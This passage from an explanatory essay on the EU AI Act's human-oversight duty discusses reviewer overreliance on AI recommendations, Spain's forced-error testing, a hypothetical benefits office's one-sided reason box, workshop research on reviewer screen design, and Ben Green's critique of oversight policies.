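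Enforcing any such duty will be hard. One bad decision rarely proves overreliance, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine working conditions and records, such as how quickly people approved cases. Sometimes the right answer is also disputed. For example, a hiring tool might select four of ten men and three of ten women for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold, but a reviewer may still judge the selection fair. A regulator would have to decide what fairness requires before counting that acceptance as an error.

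### Standards and guidance so far

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. On 7 August, the German standards body DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the English version of a draft European standard on human oversight. The comment period ended on 7 October. DIN says the draft applies to all sectors and is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If the final version keeps this focus, it may do little about workload and the other causes that deployers control.

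In October, the European Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). In November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how such standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines.

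Spain's guide, from AESIA, is more concrete and suggests that providers include a "forced error" mode, which plants errors in the system's outputs. AESIA would restrict this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This is safer than planting errors in live work, as airports do, but reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

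### A benefits office that wants reasons only for disagreement

Suppose an AI recommends granting or refusing each application for financial aid. The caseworker can accept the recommendation with one click, but must write a reason to reject it. If the AI is wrong about four of the caseworker's 40 applications a day and each reason takes five minutes, correcting all four mistakes takes 20 minutes, while accepting them takes almost no time.

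The screen probably complies with the override duty on a literal reading, because the caseworker can reject any recommendation and Article 14 does not require rejecting to be as easy as accepting. If the screen also explains the AI's limits and includes a reminder about overreliance, the office can count those duties as met too.

The general duty is harder to meet. Its purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a requirement that adds effort only when caseworkers disagree with the AI pushes them towards accepting its mistakes, as the threshold model and Kentucky's bail law suggest. On the better reading, this screen fails the duty if it noticeably lowers the catch rate, even though the override button works. That reading relies on the word "effectively", which no court has yet had to apply to this duty, since it only starts in 2027.

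The office may have good reasons for wanting an explanation when a caseworker disagrees with the AI, such as detecting favouritism or telling the provider where the AI goes wrong. But a family whose application the office refuses needs an explanation just as much when the caseworker agreed with the AI. The office could instead require an explanation for every refusal, whether or not the AI recommended it, and ask for something checkable, such as the income figure on the family's latest payslip. This would make refusing harder than granting, so the office would also need to check a sample of the applications it grants.

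Responsibility depends on who chose the design. If the provider built the one-sided reason box into the product, Article 14 applies directly. If the office added it, this is less clear, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources to implement the oversight measures the provider indicated. A regulator could argue that caseworkers who must spend longer on a case to disagree do not have the "necessary support".

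The office could settle much of this by testing. In AESIA's example of a forced error, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official must flag it and enter the correct amount. The office could test officials with the same errors, mixed with sound recommendations, on its current screen and on one that asks for a reason whether they accept or override the recommendation. AESIA also recommends recording the system's proposal and the person's final decision, so the office could see whether overrides fell after it introduced the reason box.

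The General Data Protection Regulation gives the office another reason to check, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about credit scores from the company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether an automated score had decisively shaped the lender's decision, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when everyone has complied with the AI Act's rules on awareness. If caseworkers accept nearly every output, the office's refusals may be open to challenge as automated decisions, unless an exception applies, such as a law that authorises the decisions and provides safeguards.

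### What reviewers asked for

Article 14 specifies what reviewers must be able to do, but doesn't address whether anyone could do the job well for months. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience, in four groups, to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards they discussed what had gone wrong and designed better screens on paper.

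Most of them began by regrading every answer, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout had drawn them back into old grading habits. Two groups therefore removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. They preferred to look for cases where the AI was likely to be wrong or a mistake would matter most, such as students just below the pass mark.

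Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological theory of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers:

| Aim | Considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating work | Variety of skills; meaningful oversight | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the reviewer's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
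| Autonomy | Choice of timing; choice of method | Ways to sort and group the tests |
| Relationships | With other reviewers; with the people affected; with the AI | Sharing unusual answers with colleagues |
| Tolerable demands | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | Asking the AI to regrade instead of correcting marks by hand |

Article 14 requires reviewers to understand the AI system but does not mention their own role. The most useful addition would be a requirement that they understand that role too. A caseworker who thinks the job is to decide each application will work differently from one who thinks it is to find the AI's mistakes.

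The benefits office could not simply copy the graders' designs. AESIA's guide says that an official should validate each award in a system of this kind, so removing the accept button and checking only selected cases would conflict with it. Caseworkers may also be reluctant to correct an award that is too generous. In the workshops, one participant who looked for undeserved full marks felt guilty about taking points away, while another who looked for students the AI had failed unfairly found the work more satisfying.

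The study did not test whether any of the new screens helped people catch more errors, and some suggestions could do harm. For example, two groups gave the AI a humanlike or animal character, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase overreliance.

### When a rule about oversight protects the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a more basic objection to rules like Article 14. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, which the evidence suggests they cannot. He also argued that the policies give governments and vendors a reason to use flawed algorithms and somebody else to blame when the algorithms fail.

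Suppose the benefits office's AI regularly misjudges families with irregular earnings. If no caseworkers reviewed the AI's decisions, the office might have to fix or abandon the system. Instead, it can tell critics that a trained person checks every decision, even though the caseworkers accept most of the mistakes. When a wrongful refusal becomes public, the office can blame the caseworker who clicked Accept.

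Green would rely mainly on institutions rather than individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The benefits office would have to run its forced-error test before launch, and a poor result could stop the project.

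Some researchers draw a less pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. Sterz and colleagues, whose framework Faas and colleagues use, argue that reviewers are effective if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. On this view, when reviewers fail in an experiment, one of these conditions may have been missing, so the failure doesn't prove that people cannot oversee AI. Anthropic's testers, for example, saw a bare command and had little at stake. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux also assumes that reviewers are fallible, but proposes designing institutions that anticipate their failures.

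Green's argument still holds against these replies if employers rarely provide the right conditions, because a rule can create false confidence when good oversight is possible but uncommon. His remedy could also fail, because officials and the public could approve a weak justification as casually as a caseworker approves a recommendation, and evidence from a trial may not apply once the work becomes routine.

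The AI Act deals with part of his concern. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk, so the benefits office could not avoid the Act's other duties by pointing to its caseworkers. But the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. One condition covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review", and providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it. They suggest providers should have to check their safeguards against overreliance before claiming the exemption.
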